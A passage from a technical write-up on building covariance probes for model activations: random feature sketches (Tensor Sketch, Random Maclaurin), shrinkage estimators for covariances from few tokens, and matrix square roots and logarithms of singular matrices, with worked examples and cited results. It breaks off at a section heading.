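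The squared length of the sketch is 17, while the true value of (x'x)² is 25. The error of −8 comes from bucket 1, where 1 and −4 collide. If their signs had agreed, the squared length would have been 33.

The proof that Tensor Sketch is unbiased uses this symmetry. Expanding φ(x)'φ(y) gives one term for each pair of products, one from x and one from y, that share a bucket. Pairs with the same indices always share a bucket and have the same sign, so their terms add up to (x'y)². If the indices differ, at least one random sign appears only once in the pair's term, which therefore averages to zero.

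*Tensor Sketch* (Pham and Pagh, 2025) proves that the variance at degree two is at most 8|x|⁴|y|⁴/D, the same bound as for Random Maclaurin. The factor 1/D is the probability that two different products share a bucket, and the rest of the proof reduces to the variance of a single Random Maclaurin feature. The method dates from 2013, but the original variance bound wrongly omitted the dependence on the degree. Its proof assumed that the signs s₁(i)s₂(j) of different products were more independent than they are.

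### Errors and costs for whole texts

The bounds so far concern two tokens, while a probe compares pooled matrices. A text's tokens all share the same random signs, so their errors don't average out as independent errors would. A direct bound is more useful. For sign vectors w and v, the average fourth power of w'Sv is at most 9‖S‖⁴, with a factor of three from each vector. It follows that the inner product of two pooled sketches has variance at most

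9‖Sₐ‖²‖S_b‖²/D

The collision argument gives the same bound for Tensor Sketch. *Sketching for Kronecker Product Regression and P-splines* (2017) proves a result of this form for Tensor Sketch applied to arbitrary matrices. With D = 8,192, the standard error is at most 3.3% of ‖Sₐ‖‖S_b‖.

Because sketching is linear, the same bound applies when sketches are used to estimate the squared distance between two texts' second moments. The relative standard error is at most √(8/D), or 3.1%, however large the texts' shared component is.

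The costs per text, for 50 tokens at d = 4,096 and D = 8,192, are:

| Method | Numbers stored | Memory for 10,000 texts | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full second moment | 16,777,216 | 671 GB | Td² = 839 million |
| Random Maclaurin | 8,192 | 328 MB | 2TdD = 3.4 billion |
| Tensor Sketch | 8,192 | 328 MB | T(d + D log D) = 5.5 million, times a small constant |

Random Maclaurin needs four times as many operations here as forming the full matrix, and it needs fewer only when D is below d/2. It also has to store or regenerate 67 million random signs, whereas Tensor Sketch needs two buckets and two signs per coordinate.

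Operation counts don't directly determine running time. Gao and colleagues measured 5.03 milliseconds for Tensor Sketch with 4,096 outputs and 0.77 milliseconds for full bilinear pooling with 512 channels, because Tensor Sketch uses Fourier transforms, which run less efficiently on a GPU than matrix multiplication. Both times were small compared with the 312 milliseconds for a forward and backward pass through the network.

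*Compact Tensor Pooling for Visual Question Answering* (Shi, Furlanello and Anandkumar, 2017) suggests skipping the inverse Fourier transform, but reports no experiments. A linear probe loses nothing from this, because the transform is invertible and preserves inner products up to scale. Someone who wants the usual real-valued sketch can average the transformed products over tokens, then apply one inverse transform per text. The Python library scikit-learn includes Tensor Sketch as PolynomialCountSketch.

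### The results on images

Gao and colleagues applied both sketches to second-order pooling and called the method compact bilinear pooling. They used image networks from the mid-2010s with 512 channels in the last convolutional layer, so the full feature had 262,144 numbers. They compared it with sketches of 8,192 numbers on three datasets: 200 bird species (5,994 training images), 67 kinds of indoor scene (4,017) and 47 kinds of texture (1,880).

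The results with frozen networks are the closest to a probe. The table gives classification error in percent for the smaller network, VGG-M, and the larger VGG-D:

| Dataset and network | Full bilinear | Random Maclaurin | Tensor Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, VGG-M | 29.41 | 36.42 | 31.53 |
| Birds, VGG-D | 19.90 | 21.83 | 20.50 |
| Scenes, VGG-M | 29.77 | 31.83 | 30.71 |
| Scenes, VGG-D | 22.45 | 26.11 | 23.83 |
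| Textures, VGG-M | 39.57 | 43.03 | 39.60 |
| Textures, VGG-D | 32.50 | 36.76 | 32.29 |

Tensor Sketch came within about two percentage points of the full features in every row while using 3% as many numbers. Random Maclaurin was worse in every row, by up to seven points. After the larger network was fine-tuned on birds, its error was 16.00% with full pooling, 16.14% with Random Maclaurin and 16.00% with Tensor Sketch. These fine-tuned results are less relevant to probes, because a network trained together with a sketch can adapt to it.

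The error fell only slowly as sketches got longer. On birds with the frozen VGG-M, doubling Tensor Sketch to 16,384 numbers reduced it from 31.5% to 31.1%. In the paper's text, this is 1.7% less error than full bilinear pooling, but in its tables it is 1.7 points more. Gao and colleagues recommend 2,000 to 8,000 numbers for 512 channels, but that range may not carry over to a width of 4,096.

With very few labels, Tensor Sketch did better than the full features. The scores below are mean average precision on birds, in percent, with frozen VGG-M features:

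| Training images per species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full bilinear | 12.7 | 21.5 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 53.9 |
| Tensor Sketch | 15.6 | 24.1 | 29.9 | 43.1 | 54.3 |

Gao and colleagues expected this because a classifier with fewer features has less room to overfit. That explanation is incomplete, since their classifiers penalise large weights. A linear classifier with such a penalty depends on the features only through their inner products, which the sketch approximates. If the approximation were perfect, both classifiers would give the same scores.

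The gap more likely comes from a processing step that the theory doesn't cover. Before classification, the experiments take the signed square root of every feature and scale the vector to unit length. The signed square root of a sketch doesn't approximate the signed square root of the full matrix, so the two classifiers compare texts or images differently. Both classifiers also used the same penalty strength, and tuning it separately for each might have changed the result. For probes, the advantage with few labels is a reason to test a sketch, but it is weak evidence that a sketch would help.

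### What later work on sketching improved

Much of the later theory concerns higher degrees. The variance bound for Tensor Sketch grows as 3 to the power of the degree. *Oblivious Sketching of High-Degree Polynomial Kernels* (2019) reduces this to polynomial growth by combining small sketches in a tree and compressing at each step, as Pham and Pagh explain. This improvement matters little for a covariance, which has only degree two.

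High-probability guarantees matter more for probes. With 10,000 texts there are 50 million pairs, and a variance bound alone can guarantee accuracy for all of them only with an enormous sketch, because the required D grows as 1/δ for a failure probability δ. *Almost Optimal Tensor Sketch* (2019) shows that for random-sign matrices at degree two, a length on the order of

log(1/δ)/ε² + (log(1/δ))²/ε

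is enough for a relative error of ε. Requiring all pairs to be accurate at once then adds only logarithmic factors. Kar and Karnick had proved a stronger kind of guarantee, covering every pair of vectors in a bounded region, but it requires D to grow in proportion to d.

Avron, Nguyễn and Woodruff extended subspace embeddings to polynomial kernels in *Subspace Embeddings for the Polynomial Kernel*. A subspace embedding is a random map that approximately preserves the length of every vector in a subspace at once, which is the relevant property when activations occupy few dimensions.

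*Compact Random Feature Maps* (2013) starts from Random Maclaurin features. According to Pham and Pagh, it generates more of these features than needed and then compresses them with a fast structured projection. This improves the features but still requires multiplying by large sign matrices.

Wacker and colleagues studied which random numbers to use. Among independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and variance one, random signs give the lowest variance. With Gaussian entries, q lacks the term −2Σᵢxᵢ²yᵢ², which reduces the variance. That term is negligible when activations spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, but it can be large when a few coordinates dominate, as they do in massive activations.

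They also proposed complex-valued entries, which reduce the variance when (x'y)² is at least Σᵢxᵢ²yᵢ². Nonnegative inputs, such as the outputs of the image networks above, always meet this condition, but hidden states have both signs, so many token pairs will not. Each complex feature also takes two real numbers to store, so the same storage holds twice as many real features. For two identical activations spread over many coordinates, complex entries lower the variance factor from 8 to 3, but using twice as many real features lowers it to 4. For nearly perpendicular activations, complex features have about twice the variance of real ones at equal storage.

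### A sketch does not reduce the error from few tokens

A pooled sketch is a fixed linear function of S, so it can't contain more information about the true second moment Ω than S does. Sketching preserves the squared length of any matrix on average over the random draws, including that of the error S − Ω. The relative squared error therefore stays at (PR + 1)/T for independent Gaussian tokens. With 50 isotropic tokens, it is 82 before and after sketching, for any D.

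The exact kernel has the same error. For two texts with the same Ω, the inner product of their second moments averages tr(Ω²). A text's inner product with itself averages tr(Ω²) × [1 + (PR + 1)/T], because both factors contain the same sampling noise. With 50 tokens, the diagonal entries of K are therefore about 83 times as large as the off-diagonal entries on average in the isotropic case, and 1.42 times as large with a participation ratio of 20. Extra weight on the diagonal has the same effect as a larger ridge penalty, so a kernel probe on short texts is strongly regularised even when λ is close to zero.

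A sketch can also make short texts harder to classify. In the earlier example, the two classes' variance along one direction w differs by 50%, and a probe that knows w ranks about 92% of pairs of 50-token texts correctly. Suppose the noise in the other directions is isotropic.

Sketching to 8,192 numbers preserves the length of that difference, about 0.5. But each number in the sketch mixes the noise from all the entries of S, and the noise along any direction in the sketch has a standard deviation of roughly d/√(TD) = 6.4. Even the best linear probe on the sketch would rank only about 52% of pairs correctly. The sketch keeps about 1/1,024 of the squared signal-to-noise ratio, a fraction equal to D divided by the number of distinct entries in S.

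As with random projection, the loss is much smaller if the activations span few directions. If they lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, S has only 210 degrees of freedom, and a sketch of 8,192 numbers will almost certainly preserve them all. The participation ratio within texts is therefore worth measuring before choosing D. Even a good approximation of the inner products can lose the signal if the signal is a tiny part of each matrix.

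### Sketches and projections of equal size

A learned bottleneck with k = 64 outputs 4,096 numbers, so the fair comparison is with a sketch of length 4,096. Random Maclaurin has a similar structure to the bottleneck. Its feature j is w₁'Sw₂/√D, where w₁ and w₂ are row j of the two sign matrices. This is a bottleneck with a diagonal readout and 4,096 random directions on each side instead of 64 learned ones.

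The two probes therefore restrict the weight matrix A differently. The bottleneck allows any A of rank at most 64. The sketch allows matrices of full rank, but only those in a random 4,096-dimensional subspace of the 8.4 million dimensions. The sketch fits 4,097 parameters to the labels, including a constant, compared with 528,385 for the bottleneck, and its training problem is convex. With enough labels, the bottleneck can find the direction w in the example above and recover most of the 92%, which no sketch of reasonable length can do.

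Gao and colleagues made the closest published comparison, on birds with VGG-M. Their alternative to Tensor Sketch projected the 512 channels to k principal components and then pooled, giving k² numbers. In the fine-tuned version, the projection trained along with the rest of the network. The errors in percent were:

| Numbers in the feature | PCA, frozen | Tensor Sketch, frozen | PCA, fine-tuned | Tensor Sketch, fine-tuned |
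|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 72.5 | 62.6 | 42.9 | 32.2 |
| 1,024 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 28.9 | 25.5 |
| 4,096 | 41.3 | 33.9 | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| 16,384 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 23.8 | 22.5 |

Tensor Sketch had the lowest error at every size. PCA is at a disadvantage because nearly half of its k² numbers are duplicates by symmetry, but this doesn't account for the whole gap. A frozen sketch of 4,096 numbers had a lower error than PCA with 16,384, of which 8,256 are distinct.

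Neither half of the table tests a learned projection on frozen activations, which is what a covariance probe uses. The frozen PCA projection ignored the labels, and fine-tuning changed the network as well as the projection. The images also supplied many local vectors for 512 channels, so sampling noise was a smaller problem than in a 50-token text at width 4,096. For short texts, the isotropic example suggests that a learned projection could perform much better if there are enough labels to train it.

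Projection also combines well with the other methods. Reducing the activations to 256 principal components before computing the exact kernel cuts the computation for each table by a factor of 16, so texts of up to about 200 tokens need no more computation than 50-token texts at full width. Any matrix square root should be taken before sketching, because the sketch no longer gives access to the eigenvalues.

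## Shrinking a covariance matrix estimated from few tokens

Shrinkage averages the estimated second moment S with a simpler target matrix. This is meant to reduce the sampling error in S, which kernels and sketches reproduce. From here on, S and Ω are the estimated and true second moments after projection to k dimensions, and xₜ is a projected activation.

### The weight with the smallest expected error

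Linear shrinkage towards a scaled identity replaces S with

(1 − λ)S + λμI, where μ = tr(S)/k

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and μ is the average eigenvalue of S. Shrinkage keeps the eigenvectors and trace of S and changes each eigenvalue ℓ to (1 − λ)ℓ + λμ. Any positive weight makes the matrix invertible, because the zero eigenvalues become λμ.

Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, derive the best weight by treating μ as known and equal to tr(Ω)/k. The error of the shrunk matrix is then (1 − λ)(S − Ω) + λ(μI − Ω). Since S − Ω averages to zero, the cross term vanishes when we square this and take the expectation, which leaves

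(1 − λ)²β² + λ²α², where β² = E‖S − Ω‖² and α² = ‖Ω − μI‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ* = β²/(α² + β²)

So the weight should be large if S is noisy or if the true matrix is close to isotropic. At the best weight, the expected squared error is (1 − λ*)β², which means a best weight of 0.3 reduces that error by 30%.

This derivation needs no particular distribution. For independent Gaussian tokens with mean zero, we can substitute the earlier error formula, with PR as the participation ratio of Ω:

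λ* = c/(c + T), where c = (PR + 1)/(1 − PR/k)

Shrinkage at this weight has the same effect as adding c imaginary tokens whose second moment is exactly the target.

### An example with 64 dimensions

With k = 64 and a participation ratio of 10, c is about 13. The table compares the best weight with the fixed weight of 0.1 that Hollinsworth and colleagues use in their early-fusion covariance probe. It reports squared errors relative to ‖Ω‖².

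| Tokens | Best weight | Error without shrinkage | Error at the best weight | Error at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.098 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.038 |

In this model, a shrinkage weight of 0.1 is best at about 117 tokens. Beyond about 250 tokens it is slightly worse than no shrinkage, but the error is small by then. It falls short mainly on very short texts, achieving less than half of the possible error reduction for a 20-token exchange.

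The best weight also depends on the participation ratio after projection, and nobody seems to have published that ratio for a covariance probe. If it were 30 instead of 10, the best weight would be 0.66 at 30 tokens and 0.37 at 100. Correlation between tokens raises these weights further, because the effective sample size, which is smaller, then replaces T. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not include the shrinkage weight in their hyperparameter search, so 0.1 is best regarded as a plausible default.

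### Estimating the weight from a text's own tokens

The best weight depends on the unknown Ω. Ledoit and Wolf estimate it with

b² = (1/T²) Σₜ ‖xₜxₜ' − S‖² and d² = ‖S − μI‖²

and set λ to b²/d², or to 1 if the ratio is larger. Here b² estimates β² from how much the individual outer products differ from their average, and d² estimates α² + β². Expanding the squares gives b² = (average of |xₜ|⁴ − ‖S‖²)/T, so the calculation takes almost no time once S is available.

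Ledoit and Wolf prove that this estimate converges to the best weight as the numbers of samples and dimensions grow together, with their ratio bounded. The proof assumes that the samples are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. The distribution need not be Gaussian, but its eighth moments must be bounded on average, and products of uncorrelated variables must be nearly uncorrelated on average. In their simulations, the theory was usually accurate with at least about 20 samples and 20 dimensions.

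With fewer samples the estimated weight tends to be too small. Given a single token, S equals xx', so b² is zero and the formula applies no shrinkage at all, although this is when S is least reliable. Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009), in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, point out this problem and propose oracle approximating shrinkage. They start from the formula for the best weight under a Gaussian distribution, insert a first guess for Ω, compute the shrunk matrix, and use it as the next guess. The iteration converges to

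λ = [(1 − 2/k)tr(S²) + tr(S)²] / [(T + 1 − 2/k)(tr(S²) − tr(S)²/k)]

again with a maximum of 1. This estimator assumes independent Gaussian samples with mean zero.

To compare the two in the example above, we can replace each random quantity in the formulas by its expected value:

| Tokens | Best weight | Ledoit–Wolf | Oracle approximating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
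| 10 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The weights for individual texts will scatter around these values, but by 30 tokens the choice between the estimators hardly matters. This agrees with simulations by Chen and colleagues, which used 100 dimensions and 6 to 30 samples. Their estimator came very close to the best possible weight and clearly outperformed Ledoit and Wolf's when samples were scarcest. But in one simulation with strongly dependent variables and 20 samples, its mean squared error was 475.3, slightly higher than the 472.8 of another estimator from the same paper and about the same as Ledoit and Wolf's 475.6.

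Both formulas assume that the mean is known to be zero, which is wrong for a centred covariance. If the tokens are independent and Gaussian, C multiplied by T/(T − 1) has the same distribution as S computed from T − 1 tokens with mean zero, so we can use it in the formula with T − 1 in place of T. Flasseur and colleagues derive weights for an unknown mean directly, along with an iteration that converged in a few steps in simulations with 100 variables. For correlated tokens, Bartz and Müller's correction is the better starting point.

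### One strong direction can mislead the weight

A single weight applies to the whole matrix, so a few directions of high variance can determine it. Suppose Ω has one eigenvalue of 100 and 63 eigenvalues of 1. Its participation ratio is 2.6, and the best weight on the scaled identity for 30 tokens is only 0.11. The weight is this small because the scaled identity describes the high-variance direction poorly. For the other 63 directions alone, the best weight would be 1, since the true covariance is isotropic there.

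Bartz and Müller, in *Generalizing Analytic Shrinkage for Arbitrary Covariance Structures*, prove that if the largest eigenvalues grow fast enough with the dimension, the best shrinkage weight goes to zero. They found this kind of growth in stock returns, handwritten digits, spoken letters and brain recordings. Their method sets aside the strongest directions of S and shrinks only the rest. An automatic rule determines how many to set aside. For 1,200 US stocks and windows of 150 days, standard shrinkage gave a weight of 0.09. The new method set aside 1.6 directions on average and gave a weight of 0.75, and its portfolios had significantly lower risk.

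Token activations are likely to have the same problem. An uncentred second moment has one dominant direction when the mean is large, and so does any matrix that includes an attention sink. Subtracting the mean and excluding attention sinks before shrinkage is simpler than setting directions aside afterwards, though other strong directions may remain.

### Nonlinear shrinkage

Nonlinear shrinkage also keeps the eigenvectors of S, but corrects each eigenvalue separately instead of applying the same linear function to all of them. The ideal replacement for a sample eigenvalue is v'Ωv, the true variance along its sample eigenvector v.

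Linear shrinkage can be too restrictive in the spiked model. In the earlier case with a true variance of 20, the largest sample eigenvalue was about 106 and the squared overlap was 0.15. The true variance along the leading sample eigenvector is therefore about 1 + 19 × 0.15, or 3.8. The other nonzero sample eigenvalues lie roughly between 65 and 101 and should become about 1. A straight line that maps these to about 1 can't also map 106 to 3.8. The best linear weight maps 106 to about 1.1, which removes almost all of the signal.

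In practice the true variances are unknown. *Spectrum Estimation* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2014) first estimates the eigenvalues of the true covariance, which is possible even when estimating the full matrix is not. *Quadratic Shrinkage for Large Covariance Matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf) gives an explicit formula that shrinks the inverse eigenvalues towards two targets, with weights that depend on the ratio of dimensions to samples. According to *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), linear shrinkage rarely does better than nonlinear shrinkage and is usually far from optimal.

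The advantage may be smaller for a short text. The theory behind these methods assumes many samples and many dimensions, while a projected text may have 30 tokens and 64 dimensions. If T is less than k, nonlinear shrinkage must also give the same value to every direction in which S is zero, because S does not distinguish them. Only a target that contains outside information can distinguish these directions.

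### Diagonal and pooled targets

The same derivation works for any fixed target F if we replace α² with ‖Ω − F‖². The closer F is to Ω, the more weight it should get.

A diagonal target keeps the diagonal of S and multiplies every other entry by 1 − λ. This suits data whose coordinates have very different variances and weak correlations. *Linear Shrinkage Estimation of Covariance Matrices Using Low-Complexity Cross-Validation* (2018) credits Senneret and colleagues with extending oracle approximating shrinkage to this target. For more general targets, it proposes leave-one-out cross-validation, which compares an estimate based on all samples but one with the sample left out. Neighbouring tokens in a text are correlated, so the omitted token is not independent of the rest, and the method will tend to choose too little shrinkage.

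Unlike the scaled identity, a diagonal target depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the columns of a projection changes the target, even though the columns still span the same space. Principal components are the natural choice of coordinates because their covariance over the whole corpus is diagonal. Even so, a diagonal target shrinks the products of different features, and in the motif example a weight of 1 on the target would remove the only entry that distinguishes the two sequences.

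A third option is to average the second moments of all the training texts and use the result as the target. Each text then borrows strength from the others, since the corpus shows which directions usually have high variance even if the text is too short to do so. Treating the corpus average as exact, the best common weight is

λ* = β²/(β² + τ²)

where τ² is the average squared distance between a text's true second moment and the corpus average. Take 30 tokens and a participation ratio of 10, as before, and suppose that texts typically differ from the average by 20% of its norm, so that τ² is 0.04. The best weight is then 0.90, and the relative squared error falls to 0.036, compared with 0.26 for the scaled identity.

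This greatly improves the estimate, but a probe can only use the 20% by which texts differ. A weight of 0.90 reduces that difference to 2%, and a weight of 1 gives every text the same features. The formula gives such a large weight because texts resemble each other, and it doesn't account for whether their small differences predict the label.

Bartz, Höhne and Müller (2014) simulated this trade-off in *Multi-Target Shrinkage*. They shrank the covariance of each class towards the covariances of several other data sets and then classified new recordings. Pooling all the data gave the best accuracy if the other data sets had the same class covariances, while the unshrunk covariance was best if they contained no information about the difference between the classes. Giving each data set its own weight worked well between these extremes.

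A probe can't use a separate shrinkage target for each class, because the class of a new text is unknown. Using class-specific targets only for the training texts would leak their labels into their features. The corpus average should therefore come from the training texts regardless of label, and in cross-validation from the training part of each fold.

Brain imaging offers a close parallel, with people in place of texts and time points in place of tokens. In *Optimising network modelling methods for fMRI*, Pervaiz, Vidaurre and colleagues (2020) predicted age, sex, fluid intelligence and neuroticism from connectivity matrices estimated on short scans. One of their methods shrinks each person's inverse covariance towards a group estimate. They chose the amount of shrinkage that minimised the distance between the regularised individual matrices and the unregularised group average. This criterion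 favours making people's matrices alike, which is risky when the aim is to predict how people differ. Their final comparison of more than 9,000 pipelines used prediction accuracy, which is also the right test for a probe.

### A linear probe gains nothing from fixed shrinkage

If the weight λ is the same for every text, shrinkage towards a fixed target gives a linear probe no new scores. Take a probe with weight matrix B and constant b on the shrunk features:

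trace(B'[(1 − λ)S + λF]) + b = trace([(1 − λ)B]'S) + [b + λ trace(B'F)]

The right-hand side is a linear probe on the original S, with weights (1 − λ)B and a different constant. Conversely, any probe on S with weights A and constant a equals a probe on the shrunk features with weights B = A/(1 − λ) and constant b = a − λ trace(B'F). The two sets of probes are therefore identical for any λ below 1.

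The target μI is not fixed, because μ depends on the text. But μ is itself a linear function of S, since it equals tr(S)/k. Substituting this gives a probe on S with weights

A = (1 − λ)B + λ(tr(B)/k)I

and the same constant b. This map is also invertible:

B = [A − λ(tr(A)/k)I]/(1 − λ)

We can check this by taking the trace of the second equation, which gives tr(B) = tr(A), and substituting it into the first. The same argument applies to shrinking toward the diagonal target, which only multiplies the off-diagonal entries by 1 − λ.

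In the motif example, the second moments of the two sequences have off-diagonal entries of 1/3 and 0. Shrinking towards μI with a weight of 0.1 changes these to 0.3 and 0 and leaves the diagonals unchanged. Dividing the probe's off-diagonal weights by 0.9 restores the original scores exactly.

Shrinkage can reduce the squared error of the matrix by 30% without helping the classifier. It moves each text's estimate closer to the text's true second moment, but it reduces the difference between the classes by the same factor as the noise. An unpenalised linear classifier can undo this rescaling.

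The result assumes that the readout can use any k by k weight matrix. If we shrink the full d by d matrix and then restrict the weights to rank 64, the map for the scaled identity adds a multiple of I, which has full rank, so the two sets of probes differ slightly. Even when the same scores are possible, rescaling the features can change the solution that training finds if training stops early or there are more weights than labelled texts.

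### When shrinkage does change the probe

A penalty on large weights makes the scale of the features matter. With a fixed target, a ridge penalty on B is the same as a penalty on A that is 1/(1 − λ)² times as large, or 1.23 times at λ = 0.1. Tuning the penalty therefore removes the effect of shrinkage completely, provided the constant is unpenalised. With the target μI, the penalty increases for every part of A except the multiple of the identity, so tuning leaves a small difference.

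A weight λ that varies between texts has a larger effect, because the shrunk features then include products of λ and the entries of S, which no linear probe on S can reproduce. In the 64-dimensional example, two texts with the same S but lengths of 30 and 300 tokens have best weights of 0.30 and 0.04, so shrinkage multiplies their off-diagonal entries by 0.70 and 0.96. The shorter text gets less extreme features, which may help, but the probe can also learn text length from the difference. The Ledoit–Wolf weight also depends on the spread of the lengths of the activation vectors, so the probe can learn about that spread too.

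For current probes, the most important case is a matrix function, such as the square root, applied after shrinkage. Shrinkage with weight λ changes the square root of an eigenvalue ℓ from √ℓ to √((1 − λ)ℓ + λμ), where μ is the mean eigenvalue. This is not a linear function of √ℓ. For a 2 by 2 matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0, a weight of 0.1 changes the square roots from 1 and 0 to 0.97 and 0.22. If the eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4, the same weight changes neither square root by more than 0.01. Shrinkage therefore mainly affects directions with little or no measured variance.

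The early-fusion covariance probe shrinks before taking a square root, so its shrinkage weight of 0.1 affects which scores it can produce. It also adds 0.00001 to each diagonal entry, which is negligible unless the projected activations have very little variance. Since no eigenvalue exceeds the trace, the largest eigenvalue after shrinkage is at most 577 times the smallest, and at most 24 times the smallest after the square root.

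Logarithms and inverses depend even more on the weight λ. A 30-token text in 64 dimensions gives a covariance matrix with 34 zero eigenvalues. Shrinkage raises each of them to λμ, so reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers their logarithms by 2.3 for the same text.

Strong shrinkage towards the corpus average brings all the matrices close to one fixed matrix. A smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so if the fixed matrix is well away from singular, the root or logarithm gives almost the same features as a linear map of S. Too much shrinkage could therefore undo the benefit of using a logarithm to get beyond a linear readout.

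### Choosing the weight for classification

Large variances dominate the squared error of a covariance estimate, whether or not they are related to the label. In the simulations of Bartz and colleagues, a strong direction unrelated to the class made unsuitable targets look good, and accuracy dropped sharply. Rescaling the directions to equal variance before computing the weights fixed this. In brain recordings from 80 people, they rescaled only the first five principal components, to the variance of the sixth, and only for computing the weights. With ten training trials, this version was significantly more accurate than the other methods they tried.

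Shrinkage can make a classifier less accurate than using S directly would. Bartz and Müller added noise to one randomly chosen electrode in another set of brain recordings, then trained a linear classifier that uses the inverse of the covariance. Without shrinkage, accuracy was 92.3% at every noise level. With standard shrinkage, it fell from 92.4% without added noise to 73.8% at the highest level. With their method, which sets strong directions aside, it stayed at about 93%. A likely reason for the fall is that the noisy electrode raised the average variance μ, so that even a small weight on μI added a term much larger than the variance in the useful low-variance directions.

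The same can happen in a probe that takes logarithms. Suppose there are two classes and 64 directions. One direction has variance 10,000 and the others have variance 1, except for one whose variance is 2 in the second class. Shrinking toward the target with a fixed weight of 0.1 adds about 16 to every variance. The logarithm along the informative direction then differs by only 0.05 between the classes, instead of 0.69. With 30 independent tokens, sampling error in the largest variance changes this logarithm by about 0.24 from text to text. A probe could learn to cancel this error, because the other small variances shift in the same way, but it would need labelled data.

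A probe builder should treat λ as a hyperparameter and choose it by held-out accuracy or loss. A coarse grid such as 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 is enough. At λ = 0, the diagonal needs a tiny constant added if a logarithm or inverse follows. The classifier's penalty needs tuning separately at each value of λ, because some of the apparent benefit of shrinkage may really come from a larger penalty. The rules for folds and test texts are the same as for choosing a projection.

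Searching for the shrinkage weight λ takes little compute when the projection is fixed and the target is the scaled identity. This shrinkage doesn't change the eigenvectors, so each text needs only one eigendecomposition, and only the eigenvalues have to be recomputed for each new λ. A learned projection has to be retrained for each λ, because the best directions may change as λ changes.

If texts vary widely in length, a weight of c/(c + T), with c chosen on held-out labels, is a sensible alternative to a constant weight. It has only one parameter to tune and avoids the noise of estimating a separate weight from each short text. But because this weight depends on length, it is necessary to check that the probe isn't simply using length.

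With few labels, the grid results will be noisy. At 80% accuracy on 500 held-out texts, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, although comparing weights on the same texts cancels some of this error. If several weights perform about equally well, it is reasonable to use the Gaussian formula to choose among them.

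## Taking matrix square roots and logarithms of singular covariance matrices

Applying a nonlinear function to the eigenvalues of S lets a linear probe produce new scores, which fixed shrinkage does not. The two common choices are the matrix square root and the matrix logarithm, which keep the eigenvectors of S and replace each eigenvalue ℓ with √ℓ and log ℓ, respectively.

Vision researchers use matrix square roots and logarithms because a few large eigenvalues otherwise dominate the classifier's input. If a covariance matrix has eigenvalues 100 and 1, they contribute 10,000 and 1 to its squared Frobenius norm. After the square root, they contribute 100 and 1. *A Deeper Look at Power Normalizations* (2018) describes the purpose as reducing the influence of frequent visual patterns and boosting rare ones, and dates the eigenvalue version to 2013. The square root also boosts rare directions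 in text. In a text of T tokens, a single activation of length 1 that is orthogonal to the others contributes an eigenvalue of 1/T. For 100 tokens, this is 0.01, and the square root raises it to 0.1.

### Matrix power normalisation

Li, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Is Second-order Information Helpful for Large-scale Visual Recognition?*, pooled the last layer of image networks into a centred covariance and raised its eigenvalues to a power, usually 1/2. They argue for the square root because the last layer typically supplies fewer than 200 vectors with more than 512 coordinates each, which makes the largest sample eigenvalues too large and the smallest too small. The square root moves all positive eigenvalues towards 1, which looks like shrinkage.

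They support this with a theorem. The root minimises the usual Gaussian loss plus a penalty for being far from the identity:

log det Σ + tr(Σ⁻¹S) + [tr(Σ) − log det Σ − k]

The expression in brackets is the penalty, known as the von Neumann divergence. The two log-determinants cancel, so for each eigenvalue ℓ of S we only need the s that minimises ℓ/s + s, which is s = √ℓ.

This is a weaker argument for robust estimation than it sounds. The penalty doesn't fade as T grows, so with unlimited tokens the result is the root of Ω instead of Ω. Whether taking the root improves the eigenvalues also depends on the units of the activations. With 20 independent tokens in 64 dimensions and a true variance of 1 everywhere, the 19 nonzero eigenvalues of C average 3.2. Their roots are about 1.8, which is closer to the true value of 1. If we multiply the activations by 10, the true variance becomes 100,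 the eigenvalues average 320, and their roots are about 18, which is much too small. In either case the other 45 eigenvalues stay at zero, so the root doesn't recover the missing directions.

The case for the root therefore rests on experiments. Li and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, on the ImageNet dataset with several kinds of pooling:

| Pooling | Classification error |
|---|---|
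| Maximum | 41.5% |
| Covariance, no normalisation | 40.4% |
| Covariance, root of each entry | 39.9% |
| Covariance, matrix root | 38.5% |
| Covariance, matrix logarithm | 42.2% |

These scores are now of historical interest, and the networks were trained together with the pooling layer, whereas a probe uses a frozen model. Exponents between 0.4 and 0.9 made little difference.

The poor result for the logarithm is more relevant to short texts. Each image gave 169 vectors with 256 coordinates, so at least 87 eigenvalues were zero. The logarithm is undefined at zero, so *Training Deep Networks with Structured Layers by Matrix Backpropagation* (2015), which introduced this kind of layer, adds a small constant to the diagonal. With the suggested constant of 0.001, a direction with no measured variance gets a logarithm of −6.9, which is larger in magnitude than the 3.9 for a strong direction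 with an eigenvalue of 50. Li and colleagues blame this reversal for the high error, and report that tuning the constant hardly helped.

### The logarithm of a short text's covariance

The problem is worse for a short text. With 20 tokens and k = 64, the covariance matrix has 45 zero eigenvalues. If we add 0.00001 to the diagonal, each of these becomes 0.00001, and its logarithm is −11.5.

Suppose that C has a trace of 1 and 19 equal nonzero eigenvalues, each with a logarithm of −2.9. The 45 empty directions then account for 97% of the squared Frobenius norm of the logarithm, although the text's activations do not vary along them. Dividing the constant by ten lowers the logarithm in each empty direction by another 2.3, as with the shrinkage weight.

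The matrix still contains some information about the text because it shows which directions the tokens span. But the values for those directions are almost alike, since they are all far above −11.5 whether the variance is tiny or large. The overall size of the features mostly reflects the constant and the number of tokens.

### The square root depends on text length

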